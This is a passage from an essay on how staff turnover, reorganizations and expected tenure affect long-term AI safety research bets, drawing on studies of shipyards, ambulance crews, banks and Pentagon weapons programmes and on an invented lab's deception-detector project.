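Researchers have been able to compare public agencies, which have been through many more reorganizations than AI labs. *More Reforms, Less Innovation?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2017) combined a survey of public organizations in Flanders, Belgium, with records of their past structural reforms, such as mergers and splits. Frequently reformed organizations tended to have cultures less favourable to innovation. The study tested the explanation that people who feel threatened fall back on familiar routines, while their leaders tighten control.

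This is a correlation, and troubled organizations may both innovate less and attract more reforms. The survey also measured culture rather than results, so its scores do not translate into months of lost work. The proposed explanation is still relevant to safety research, because a researcher who expects another reorganization next year has a reason to choose a familiar project that she can finish before then.

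*Process and Impact of Mergers of NHS Trusts* (Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues, 2002) found that managers lost focus on services during mergers of health service organizations in London, and that planned improvements were delayed by at least 18 months. The study drew on staff interviews and documents, and examined four of the merged organizations in depth. It had no comparison group of similar trusts that had not merged, so some of the delay may have had other causes.

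Merging hospitals is a far bigger job than changing who runs a research team, so 18 months is probably much too high for an AI lab. But even small delays add up when changes are frequent. OpenAI changed the structure of its preparedness work three times in about 16 months, in spring 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. If the staff lost one month of productive work to each change, they lost about 19% of their time over that period.

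## What organizations forget when people leave

When a researcher leaves the company rather than changing teams, her former colleagues have only what she taught them or wrote down. *Organizational forgetting* is the measurable loss of an organization's knowledge over time. Economists have studied it mostly in factories, where they can count what workers produce. No published study appears to have measured it at an AI lab, so the claims below about what labs forget are inferences from other kinds of work.

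### A stock of knowledge that leaks

The standard equation treats knowledge as a stock that grows with experience and shrinks with time:

K_t = λK_(t−1) + q_t

K_t is the stock of knowledge at the end of period t, which is usually a month or a quarter. q_t is the experience gained during that period, which researchers normally measure by output, such as the number of ships a yard built. λ is the share of the earlier stock that is still useful, so 1 − λ is the rate of forgetting. If a shipyard has 100 ships' worth of experience and a λ of 0.9, and it builds 10 ships this month, it ends the month with 0.9 × 100 + 10 = 100. The new experience only replaces what the yard forgot.

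If a shipyard builds q ships every month and retains a fraction λ of its knowledge from one month to the next, its stock of knowledge eventually levels off at q/(1 − λ). That is 25 months' worth of output for a yard that loses 4% of its knowledge a month, and four months' worth for one that loses 25%.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers find the value of λ that best fits the hours of labour each ship took. If recent output predicts productivity much better than older output does, their estimate of λ is low.

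*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) applied this method to Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards learned quickly, cutting the time needed to build a ship about eightfold. But they seemed to forget 15–25% of their knowledge a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated a loss of about 4% a month in Lockheed's production of a passenger jet, the L-1011. Raising λ to the power of 12 converts these monthly figures to yearly ones.

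| Estimate | Loss per month | Knowledge left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Lockheed aircraft, 2000 | About 4% | 61% |

The 2007 estimate comes from *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* by the economist Peter Thompson (not the Thompson who wrote about many hands). He used original records from the National Archives to adjust for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". The 3–6% in the table comes from *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which attributes it to him.

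The aircraft result has critics too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had been economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They added strikes, parts shortages and demand for spare parts to a model of production costs, and these factors explained most of what others had attributed to forgetting. Costs at both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. However, the strikers came back, and managers had kept the production lines going in the meantime, so the strikes show that a company can recover from a temporary absence of workers, which is easier than replacing people who have left permanently.

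### Separating departures from fading skills

Even if the shipyards did forget, turnover may not have been the cause. Argote and her colleagues included hiring and firing in their analysis and found no significant effect on productivity. In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, López and Suñé describe this finding and a similar null result from 36 pizza stores.

Turnover rates may be a poor measure of what a company loses. If one company replaces its best worker and another replaces a beginner, both record the same turnover. David and Brachet avoided this problem in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) by tracking individual ambulance crews in Mississippi. They used about 613,000 calls to accidents and other injuries between 1991 and 2005 to calculate each paramedic's experience. For the last five years of that period, they measured how long crews took to get patients to hospital.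 Dispatchers sent whichever crew was close and available, so experienced paramedics did not systematically get the easier cases.

The ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, so only about 24% lasted a year. David and Brachet found that after a quarter, a company kept 77% of a paramedic's past experience if the paramedic stayed, but only 37% if the paramedic left. Fading skills therefore removed 23 percentage points, and departure removed another 40, almost twice as much. If these rates continue for a year, the company keeps 35% of the stayer's experience and 2% of the leaver's. David and Brachet attributed about 62% of the forgetting to turnover.

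The loss of experience was large, but it lengthened patients' journeys only slightly. A paramedic with 50% more experience reached the hospital about 40 seconds sooner, on a trip that averaged 36 minutes. Newly hired paramedics also have standard training when they start. Nobody trains people to run the invented lab's deception detector before they join, so replacing its designer would probably do more damage than replacing a paramedic.

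Skills also faded when people did not use them. A paramedic's injury call took about a second longer for each day since the last one, and experience with medical emergencies such as strokes helped little with injuries. By analogy, a safety researcher who changes teams will still be able to explain her old project a month later, but probably less well after three years.

Average experience can also fall without anyone leaving. López and Suñé followed a line of workers who cut salted cod with a fast-moving saw. Beginners were slow because they were afraid of getting hurt. The study measured experience in shifts, capped at 100. If three beginners join three workers at the cap, the average drops from 100 to 50. The line's productivity fell when the company brought in temporary staff for busy periods, even though the permanent workers knew as much as before.

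This was one production line, but a fast-growing AI lab probably has the same problem, since each veteran has more newcomers to teach.

### How much turnover hurts performance

Two 2013 papers pooled studies of turnover from many industries. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw) found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues) found a correlation of only −0.03 overall, but −0.12 for measures of quality and safety and −0.08 for turnover among managers.

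The two reviews covered different sets of studies. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined them with a third review and newer work, 159 studies in total. It found an overall correlation of −0.04, so Park and Shaw's figure is probably too strong as an average. The correlation for innovation was stronger, at −0.23.

The last column of the table converts these numbers into the chance that an organization with below-median turnover has above-median performance, assuming turnover and performance both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

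| Measure of performance | Correlation with turnover | Chance of above-median performance with low turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, 2016 review | −0.04 | 51% |
| Quality and safety, 2013 review | −0.12 | 54% |
| Overall, Park and Shaw | −0.15 | 55% |
| Innovation, 2016 review | −0.23 | 57% |

These average effects are so modest that predicting a company's performance from its turnover rate alone would be little better than tossing a coin. The correlations also do not prove that turnover causes worse performance, since people may leave an organization because it is doing badly.

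The figure for innovation is the largest in the table and probably the most relevant to research labs. But none of these measures shows whether an organization can still explain a decision it made four years ago. An AI lab could lose everyone who remembers why it chose a safety strategy and still release excellent models. It would notice the loss only when it needed to interpret a result.

The averages also hide differences in how well organizations prepare for turnover. *When does employee turnover matter?* (Hong, 2025) examined IT projects at 94 US federal agencies between the 2015 and 2021 financial years. Turnover among IT staff caused less delay where a chief information officer had central authority and where agencies had standardized their tasks. Both helped most when the person leaving was a manager or left voluntarily.

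A safety team could standardize how it runs a test so that a new colleague can repeat it, but it can't standardize how to choose a test that would reveal a deceptive model, because nobody yet knows which test would. Central authority might be easier to copy. If one office has to approve every change to a bet's goal, the next person in that office at least knows which changes to ask about. This is an inference from government IT, where project teams usually know what they are supposed to deliver.

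### What nobody wrote down

People can write down only part of what they know. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and copy it, while tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated and perhaps nobody can. For example, a baker can write down a recipe but may not be able to explain how the dough feels when it is ready.

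The two sociologists drew on the history of nuclear weapons. Physicists at first expected the hard part of the wartime bomb project to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, the sociologists recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

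MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons designers learned much of their craft by doing it and passed it on in person. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, people could in a limited sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted to build a weapon from them would have to reinvent part of the process. MacKenzie and Spinardi also worried that once full nuclear tests had stopped, fewer and fewer designers would have seen one, yet designers would still have to judge whether a small change to an ageing weapon mattered.

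AI safety teams may lose knowledge in a similar way when researchers leave. Someone who has spent two years looking at a detector's mistakes may sense that a result is too good to be true before she can say why. But software is much easier to copy than a bomb, and a successor can rerun an old experiment in an afternoon if the code still works. The comparison with bomb-making is therefore more convincing for the loss of judgment than for the loss of technique.

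Much of what a safety team knows could be written down, but people never get round to it. Suppose the invented lab's team spent four months of 2024 training its detector on lies about medical advice. The detector learned to flag any conversation about medicine, so the team abandoned the method and published nothing. In 2027 the new head, unaware of this, tries it again. If all eight people work on it for another four months, the lab loses 32 person-months to repeating the mistake.

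The researcher also had a reason for setting the threshold at 90. In 2024, human reviewers read a sample of the model's conversations, and she calculated that they could cope if the detector missed no more than 10 deceptions in 100. The lab stopped that review in 2026. It should then have raised the threshold, because nobody was checking what the detector missed. Her successor lowered it, partly because he did not know that the threshold depended on the review.

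Levitt and March (1988) argue that routines can survive a lot of turnover, though they preserve "the lessons, but not the history". A lab may keep running a monthly detector test for years after the last person who knows the reason for its threshold has left. That works until circumstances change and someone has to decide whether the old lesson still applies.

Teams also learn the weaknesses of their own tests. The detector's designers might know that the deceptions they planted all came from short conversations and that the detector does much worse on long ones, so they discount a good score. A colleague who inherits the test sees only the score, and may tell the board that the detector is ready for a model that works on tasks for days.

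A lab is less likely to forget these things if several people know each of them. At OpenAI's rate of departures, the chance that someone who knows the reason for the threshold is still at the lab after four years is about 45% if one person knew it at the start and 83% if three did. These figures assume that people leave independently, which is often untrue. The 2016 review by Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other changes in personnel, such as transfers and dismissals.

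### Knowledge that moves to other labs

Experience that a lab loses is not always lost to AI safety. When David and Brachet calculated how much experience a company loses with a departing paramedic, they counted only its value to that company. The paramedic may be saving time for another ambulance service the next day. Likewise, Jan Leike could keep using what he had learned at OpenAI after he moved to Anthropic.

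Tacit knowledge may spread especially well when researchers change labs, because it is hard to put in a paper. Without turnover, each lab might have to learn the same practical lessons separately. Confidentiality agreements limit what people can say about their old employer's projects, but researchers still remember which kinds of experiment tend to fail.

Publication preserves knowledge more reliably because it does not depend on where anyone works. Researchers anywhere can learn from the disappointing results on sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind published, and they still could if the whole team resigned. A lab that publishes its failed experiments therefore loses much less knowledge when people leave.

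Researchers rarely publish the details that a successor needs. A paper might report that a detector caught 60 of 100 deceptions without mentioning that the lab stopped a review in 2026. Some safety findings are also too sensitive to publish, for example because they describe how to get past a safeguard. Knowledge that moves to another lab can help the field learn, but it does little to keep the first lab accountable.

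### Asking an AI about old decisions

AI might greatly reduce the harm from departures by making old records easier to use. AI labs do much of their work in writing, through code, experiment logs, shared documents and messages. In the past, a new head of the detector project would have had to read thousands of pages to find out why the threshold was 90. Now he can ask a language model to search them. If the researcher explained her calculation to a colleague in a message in January 2024, the model may find it in minutes.

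This could weaken the analogy with ambulance crews and shipyards, whose managers had no such tool. It should help most with knowledge that people wrote down but did not organize. AI agents that run experiments can also log every step, including failures that a human researcher would not bother to record.

The model cannot find a conversation held over lunch. The lab may have deleted old messages, or restricted access to them after the reorganization. The model may also make up a plausible reason for the threshold when the records contain none, so the new head should ask to see the original message. Even a perfect record won't help if nobody learns from it. NASA lost a second space shuttle 17 years after the first, after making some similar mistakes.

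The hardest problem is that people have to know what to ask, and the invented lab's board had never heard of the threshold. A lab could avoid this by having a model compare each project's current goal with its original proposal every few months and send any differences to the board. In 2027 the board would then have been told that "at least 90 of 100" had become "useful signals", and given any explanation in the records.

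How well this works is still unknown, but a lab could test it with a small experiment. It could choose ten old projects whose leaders are still there, ask a model 20 questions about the reasons behind each one, and have the leaders mark the answers. If the model answered 170 of the 200 questions correctly, declined to answer 20 and made up answers to the other 10, the lab would know roughly how far to trust it on projects whose leaders have left.

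### When newcomers help

Some turnover may be good for an organization. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization trying to learn a set of facts about the world. Each member has a belief about each fact, or no opinion, and so does the organization as a whole. March called the organization's beliefs its code. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is.

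Suppose there are 30 facts and the code is wrong about one of them. If all the members quickly adopt the code, they adopt its mistake too, and nobody is left to correct it. A newcomer who replaces one of them starts with random beliefs and usually knows less than the person who left. But after learning most of the code, she may still disagree with her colleagues about the fact they have wrong. She is then right more often than the code, and the organization can learn from her.

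In March's simulation, moderate turnover improved the code when members adopted it quickly. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the model, also found that low levels of turnover helped. These results fit the exception that Denrell and colleagues found, in which replacing some people eventually helped an organization that had settled into a bad routine. A newcomer may also be more willing to end a failing project than its founder would be.

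The evidence from real organizations is weaker. The 2016 review found that higher turnover went with less innovation, which suggests that fresh ideas don't usually outweigh lost knowledge. It also found slight evidence that performance is best at some middle level of turnover, but the effect was too small for a manager to work out what that level would be.

March's argument also gives a fast-growing AI lab little reason to welcome departures. In his model, the benefit comes from new arrivals, and a lab that doubles in size every year already has many. These newcomers may also disagree little with their colleagues if they come from rival labs where people hold similar beliefs about which safety methods will work.

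A lab can get some of the same benefit without losing anyone. For example, it could ask each new researcher to read the proposal for a major bet in her first week and write down her doubts. After a year of working with people who believe in the project, she may no longer think to raise them.

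## How expected tenure shapes which bets are made and which are abandoned

Expected turnover can change what a lab works on before anyone leaves. A researcher who expects to be gone in two years has a reason to choose a project she can finish in one. A leader who expects to stay may keep a failing project alive because it was her idea. Longer expected tenure should therefore reduce the bias toward short projects but make failing ones more likely to continue.

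### What a result four years away is worth

Suppose a researcher cares about a result only if she is still at the lab when it arrives, and values it 10% less for each year she has to wait. If R is the lab's two-year retention rate, the weight she gives to a result in year T is the chance that she is still there multiplied by her own discount:

weight = R^(T/2) × 0.9^T

At the 67% retention rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI, a result four years away gets a weight of 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.29, so an employee would treat a success worth 100 points to the lab as worth 29 today.

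| Two-year retention | Weight of a result in one year | Weight of a result in four years | How many times more valuable the four-year result must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 67% | 0.74 | 0.29 | 2.5 |

The top row also applies to the lab, if it expects to survive and discounts at the same rate. If a four-year project would be twice as valuable as a one-year alternative, the lab should prefer the longer project. At a retention rate of 80%, the researcher would narrowly prefer it too, but at 67% she would choose the shorter one.

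This calculation leaves out several reasons to care about a result after leaving. Former colleagues will remember whose idea it was, and she may still own shares in the lab. Many people also go into AI safety because they fear a catastrophe, which would affect them wherever they worked. Let k be the share of her interest in the result that survives her departure, and s the chance that she stays:

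weight = [s + (1 − s)k] × 0.9^T

At OpenAI's retention rate, the four-year weight rises from 0.29 to 0.48 if k is one half, and to 0.66 if k is 1, the same as for someone certain to stay. So expected tenure may have little effect on how much a committed researcher wants her method to work.

Expected tenure may matter more for how a researcher treats the risk of failure, because k is probably higher for good news than for bad. Someone who has left can put a success on her CV and keep quiet about a failure. Suppose a bet has an even chance of adding 100 points to her reputation or taking 100 away. If she always had to face the result, the bet's average value to her would be zero. If she can claim a success from anywhere but suffers from a failure only if she has stayed, and she has a 45% chance of staying, the average is 50 − 0.45 × 50 = 27.5 points. Short tenure can therefore encourage extravagant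 promises as well as timid projects.

### Quick results and careers

In Narayanan (1985), a manager knows things about her decisions that outsiders do not. She sometimes chooses projects that bring early profits at shareholders' expense, because she hopes to raise her pay by building her reputation sooner. This temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms.

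Experience affects which bets researchers make because employers learn most from a person's early results. Suppose each result is as informative as everything an employer knew about a researcher before her first one. The first result then moves the employer's estimate of her ability halfway towards that result, but the tenth moves the estimate only one-eleventh of the way. New researchers therefore have the most to gain from results they can show this year, and in a lab that doubles in size every year, most researchers are new.

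Lab staff rarely have fixed contracts, so the nearest equivalent of contract length is how long they expect to stay. Applying the model to them is an inference. The model also assumes that the manager is motivated by higher pay, which fits some safety researchers much better than others.

### When a successor will check the work

Expecting to hand over a job can also make people more honest. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina. Each loan officer managed the bank's relationship with a firm and also rated its default risk, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own work. The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years, so officers knew roughly when a successor might take over the file.

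The researchers compared these ratings, which ran from 1 for the safest firms to 5 for the riskiest, with other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after adjusting for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The ratings also became better predictors of default where the bank did not end up replacing the officer, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them.

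The officers' careers help explain this. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, it did two to four times as much damage to the first officer's career. The successor suffered no penalty for reporting bad news in the first six months.

An AI lab could copy this by fixing a handover date for each bet in advance and asking the new leader for a written assessment within six months. But the threat worked on people who planned to stay at the bank. All but one of the loan officers still worked there when the seven-year sample ended. A researcher who is about to join a competitor has much less to fear from what her successor finds. The successor also needs a standard to judge the work against. The bank could check whether firms had repaid their loans, but the new head of the detector project at the invented lab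 did not know about the threshold of 90.

### Defending a failing bet

But keeping the original leader risks *escalation of commitment*, which means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because one chose it oneself. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the example of the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. The company continued despite regulatory setbacks and rising costs, and eventually spent more than $6 billion on a plant that never operated commercially.

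Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) provide better evidence than a single disaster can of why people persist with failing decisions. In *Escalation at the credit window*, they followed 132 California banks for nine years. They predicted that banks would give up on problem loans more readily after senior managers left, because the new managers had not approved those loans. Executive turnover did predict both how much banks set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt they wrote off. Losses and write-offs did not predict turnover, which makes it less likely that the banks were simply firing people over bad loans.

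Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, similarly found that after a change in top management, companies were more likely to sell a recent acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65. The retirements are useful evidence because a chief executive's age is unrelated to how an acquisition is performing.

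New leaders also have selfish reasons to admit losses. Investors will blame a first-year write-off on the previous management, and later years will look better by comparison. The bank and acquisition studies therefore show that newcomers behave differently, but not that they have better judgment.

The same newcomers may over-invest later. According to Picker's summary, *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that US companies invested less and sold more assets in a chief executive's early years. The annual investment rate, which had a median of 24%, was about 6 percentage points lower in the first three years than afterwards. The economists suggest that new chief executives shed poor assets their predecessors would not abandon, then over-invest as they gain control of the board. If AI labs follow the same pattern, a bet will be most at risk just after a new leader arrives, and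 the new leader's own bets will be hard to stop a few years later.

None of this research counts the good projects that newcomers dropped. Weisbach, for example, looked at acquisitions that had lost money or had a poor reputation. Suppose a lab has ten long-term bets, six failing and four sound. The leaders who started them would stop two of the failing bets and none of the sound ones. New leaders would stop five of the failing bets but also two of the sound ones, because slow research can look like failed research. Suppose also that continuing a failing bet wastes $2 million and stopping a sound one loses $10 million.

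- Founders waste $8 million on four failing bets.
- New leaders waste $2 million on one failing bet and lose $20 million by stopping two sound ones.

The new leaders are better at recognizing failure than the founders, but they cost the lab almost three times as much. They would match the founders only if a sound bet were worth no more than $3 million. These numbers are invented, but escalation may well be the cheaper mistake when most bets fail and the few successes are very valuable.

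People sometimes stop projects they started, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely did with sparse autoencoders. But that team had other research to move to. A leader whose whole team exists to pursue one method would find it much harder to stop.

A lab can also keep the founder but let someone else decide whether to continue. Most earlier evidence for this idea came from students in controlled settings, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organization and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). In the invented lab, the researcher could stay in charge of the detector and explain its results every year, while an executive who had no part in the 2024 decision controlled the next year's budget.

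### American weapons programmes

The US military has faced this mismatch for decades. An official from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House committee that weapons programmes often take 10 to 15 years to reach production, according to Nextgov's *Official*. The undersecretaries in charge of buying weapons had averaged 20 months in the job since 1987. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reported that by July 2026 the average time to deliver a new capability had risen to more than 12 years.

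GAO found that managers of 39 major programmes stayed about 17 months on average, according to Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements*. At that rate, a 12-year programme would have eight or nine managers. In 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Young, began enforcing a 2005 policy that required managers of major development programmes to sign an agreement to stay for three or four years, or until the nearest milestone. The agreement, which acquisition and finance officials also signed, set out the programme's expected cost, schedule and performance for that period.

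Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* recounts that a 1965 directive required programme managers at the US Defense Department to stay for three years, with little effect. Congress legislated four-year tours in 1984, but a later investigation found that average tenure had fallen to less than two years. Military officers need a variety of postings to win promotion, so a long stay in one programme could damage their careers.

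Five years after Young's agreements, Arena, Blickstein and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Management Perspectives Pertaining to Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 4* that managers who had finished their terms had served an average of 33 months. The RAND researchers would not conclude that tenure had lengthened, even though this was nearly double the earlier figure, because too many managers in their data were still in the job.

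The two averages may also measure different things. Snider (2011), in *An Analysis of the Relationship Between the Professionalism of Defense Acquisition Program Managers...*, used the Pentagon's regular reports on major programmes from 1997 to 2010. When a report came out, the manager named in it had been in the post for 17.3 months on average. Managers who had completed their terms had served an average of 32.4 months. Both numbers describe the same group, since someone who stays for 32 months will on average be about halfway through when a report comes out. A congressional report in 1990 had put average tenure at 32 months, so tenure may have hardly changed in twenty years. A comparison of AI labs could mislead in the same way if it set current staff's time in post at one lab against leavers' full tenure at another.

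### Did longer-serving managers control costs better?

Snider also tested whether programmes did better under managers who stayed longer. He compared each manager's tenure with the change in the weapon's unit cost, allowing for the weapon's type and complexity, the branch of the military and earlier cost changes, and found no significant relationship. In his fullest analysis of completed terms, an extra year in the post was associated with unit costs about 0.1 percentage points lower. The plausible range runs from about 1 point lower to 0.8 points higher, so any benefit was probably small.

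A separate analysis of shorter reporting periods did show a modest benefit from tenure, but the benefit was no longer significant once Snider controlled for the previous period's costs. That adjustment might hide a real effect, since the same manager was often responsible for both periods.

His explanation is that other influences outweigh the manager's. One former official he interviewed said the MX missile programme succeeded because Congress and the Pentagon supported it, the money arrived and the technology was ready in time. The official thought even the best manager would have failed without those things.

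The result is good reason not to expect longer tenure to make safety bets succeed. It is weaker evidence about accountability, because cost growth does not measure whether anyone can explain a decision. Hardly any of these managers can have stayed for a whole programme, so Snider's data could not show what happens when one person stays from proposal to result.

GAO's *Best Practices* (2005) describes successful commercial firms that required managers to stay until their product was finished, mainly to hold them accountable. The firms made this easier by improving products in small steps, which kept each project short enough for managers and senior leaders to complete. An AI lab could similarly split a four-year bet into stages of about a year, provided each stage produced evidence that someone could judge.

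The companies gave their managers authority over money and staff as well. Pentagon managers could not control their funding or refuse new requirements, and had to keep competing with other programmes for money. They could lose their budget if they gave an honest estimate, so they had reason to delay tests that might bring bad news. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team were in a similar position when they had to keep asking for the computing power the company had promised. Making such people stay for four years would not have given them the means to succeed.

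In November 2025 the Pentagon tried again. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* sets out minimum four-year terms for programme managers, with two-year extensions and incentives tied to outcomes. New "portfolio acquisition executives", each responsible for a group of programmes, will also serve at least four years. The Washington Times (2025) reported that scorecards would track their progress and that they could earn extra pay for delivering weapons on time. In *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, Lopez (2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling each executive the "single accountable official" for a portfolio.

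It is too soon to know whether this attempt will do better than the 1984 law, which set the same four-year term. Even a manager who gets an extension will serve for only half of a 12-year programme. Rewarding managers for what they deliver during their term also gives them a reason to favour work they can deliver before it ends.

### Judging a decision before its result is known

If the people who choose a bet will probably leave before the result arrives, their managers might judge them by how they chose it. Psychologists call this process accountability and have compared it with outcome accountability for decades. Most early experiments favoured process accountability.

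Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review this work in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people estimated the attitudes of others. Those who expected to explain how they reached their answers gave better-calibrated probabilities than those whose reward depended on accuracy. (Probabilities are well calibrated if things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Simonson and Staw (1992) found that holding people accountable for how they made decisions also made them less inclined to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. One proposed reason is that people who can defend their method feel safe even if they are unlucky, while pressure to be right makes thinking more rigid.

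These benefits may not carry over to a workplace. Most participants in the process groups did not know which methods their judges would approve of, so they had to think carefully enough to satisfy anyone. Employees usually know what their managers like to hear, so they can follow the approved procedure and blame bad luck when the result disappoints. The interviews may also have improved the work of participants in the process groups by making them feel that the experimenters respected their views.

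Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability helps under some conditions and has no effect or does harm under others, and later experiments support this. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgments in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, by another team, reported the null result stated in its title. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that holding people accountable generally did not help with highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made their judgments worse.

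In the most relevant experiment, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants could answer up to 137 questions about the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The process group had to follow guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The outcome group received the same training, but the organizers judged its members on accuracy alone.

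Outcome accountability produced more accurate forecasts, and its lead grew over the ten months. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people judged on results are free to drop a standard method that isn't working. But the process group was better at sharing knowledge, and other people who read its members' explanations made more accurate forecasts.

Both findings matter for a lab with high turnover. The outcome group could learn because its questions kept resolving, but a researcher with a four-year bet gets only one result. Suppose good research leaders choose bets that succeed 40% of the time, and poor ones choose bets that succeed 20% of the time. If a board starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be either, one success should raise its confidence that she is good to 67%, and one failure should lower it to 43%. A good leader would typically need about 28 such bets before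 the board was 95% confident in her. Even if she ran four at a time, that would take 28 years.

Process accountability encourages the kind of explanation a successor needs to interpret the verdict, so its advantage in sharing knowledge could matter more to a lab than it did in the tournament. The tournament did not test this directly, because its readers used the explanations within months.

A lab can also borrow from outcome accountability by asking researchers for forecasts that resolve while they are still there. In January 2024 the researcher might have given an 80% chance that the detector would catch at least 30 of 100 planted deceptions within a year, and a 50% chance that it would work on conversations twice as long as those in its training data. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.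 An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. After twenty such forecasts, the board would know something about how well she understands her project. Even if she is right about every step, she could still be wrong about whether planted deceptions resemble real ones.

### Pay that depends on a later result

Banks have tried to give people a financial stake in the later results of their decisions. British rules require banks to hold back part of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks and pay it out over several years. A bank can cancel the unpaid part or, through *clawback*, demand back money it has already paid. Rules that took effect in 2015 let banks claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. In October 2025 regulators shortened the time the most senior bankers must wait for their held-back bonuses but kept clawback.

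Clawback is meant for misconduct and serious failures of risk management, so a banker who makes a careful loan that goes bad should keep her bonus. A safety researcher whose honest bet fails deserves the same protection. It is hard to tell how much the British rules have changed bankers' behaviour, because the rules took effect at the large banks at about the same time, and regulators were also making banks hold more capital.

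Theory suggests that deferred pay solves only part of the problem. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* (Marinovic and Varas, 2019) models a manager who can manipulate her results. The best contract defers her pay, but a growing share of it vests towards the end of her career. Her pay then depends heavily on short-term performance, so she manipulates the results most in her final years. Longer deferral may still make managers more candid. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* predicts that managers who must wait longer for their shares will disclose more bad news, since a temporary fall in the share price matters less to them.

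No major AI lab appears to have published a scheme that ties pay or shares to the result of a long-term safety bet. Microsoft announced a related scheme in 2024, tying part of its senior leaders' pay to progress in cybersecurity, where feedback comes much faster. Ordinary shares in a lab reward people for its commercial value, so they give a safety researcher little reason to care whether a particular detector works, and might even discourage her from announcing that it doesn't.

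The effects of a deferred bonus would depend on its terms. If researchers lose the bonus when they leave, more of them will stay, but they will also have another reason to defend a failing project until the payment date. If they keep it, the weight of a payment four years away rises from 0.29 to 0.66, because the chance of leaving no longer reduces its value. Paying only for success would tempt whoever is in charge to lower the threshold for it, as the new head did at the invented lab.

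A lab could instead pay for a clear verdict on the project. For example, it could promise the detector's designer $100,000, payable in January 2028, if she left a full record of her reasons and came back to explain them to the board, even if she worked elsewhere by then. She would get the money whether the detector caught 60 deceptions or 95, and someone else would run the test. If each of the eight staff costs $500,000 a year, the payment would add about 0.6% to the project's four-year cost of $16 million.

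## Post-mortems of incidents and reviews of strategies

A record of a bet, however complete, is useful only if somebody goes back to it. Software companies have a well-developed routine for doing this after an incident. They write a *post-mortem*, which sets out what happened, why, and what will change. A *strategy review* is a dated review of whether a bet is still worth making, held whether or not anything has gone wrong. AI labs have published several post-mortems, but a bet that takes four years to fail needs a strategy review.

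### How Google writes a post-mortem

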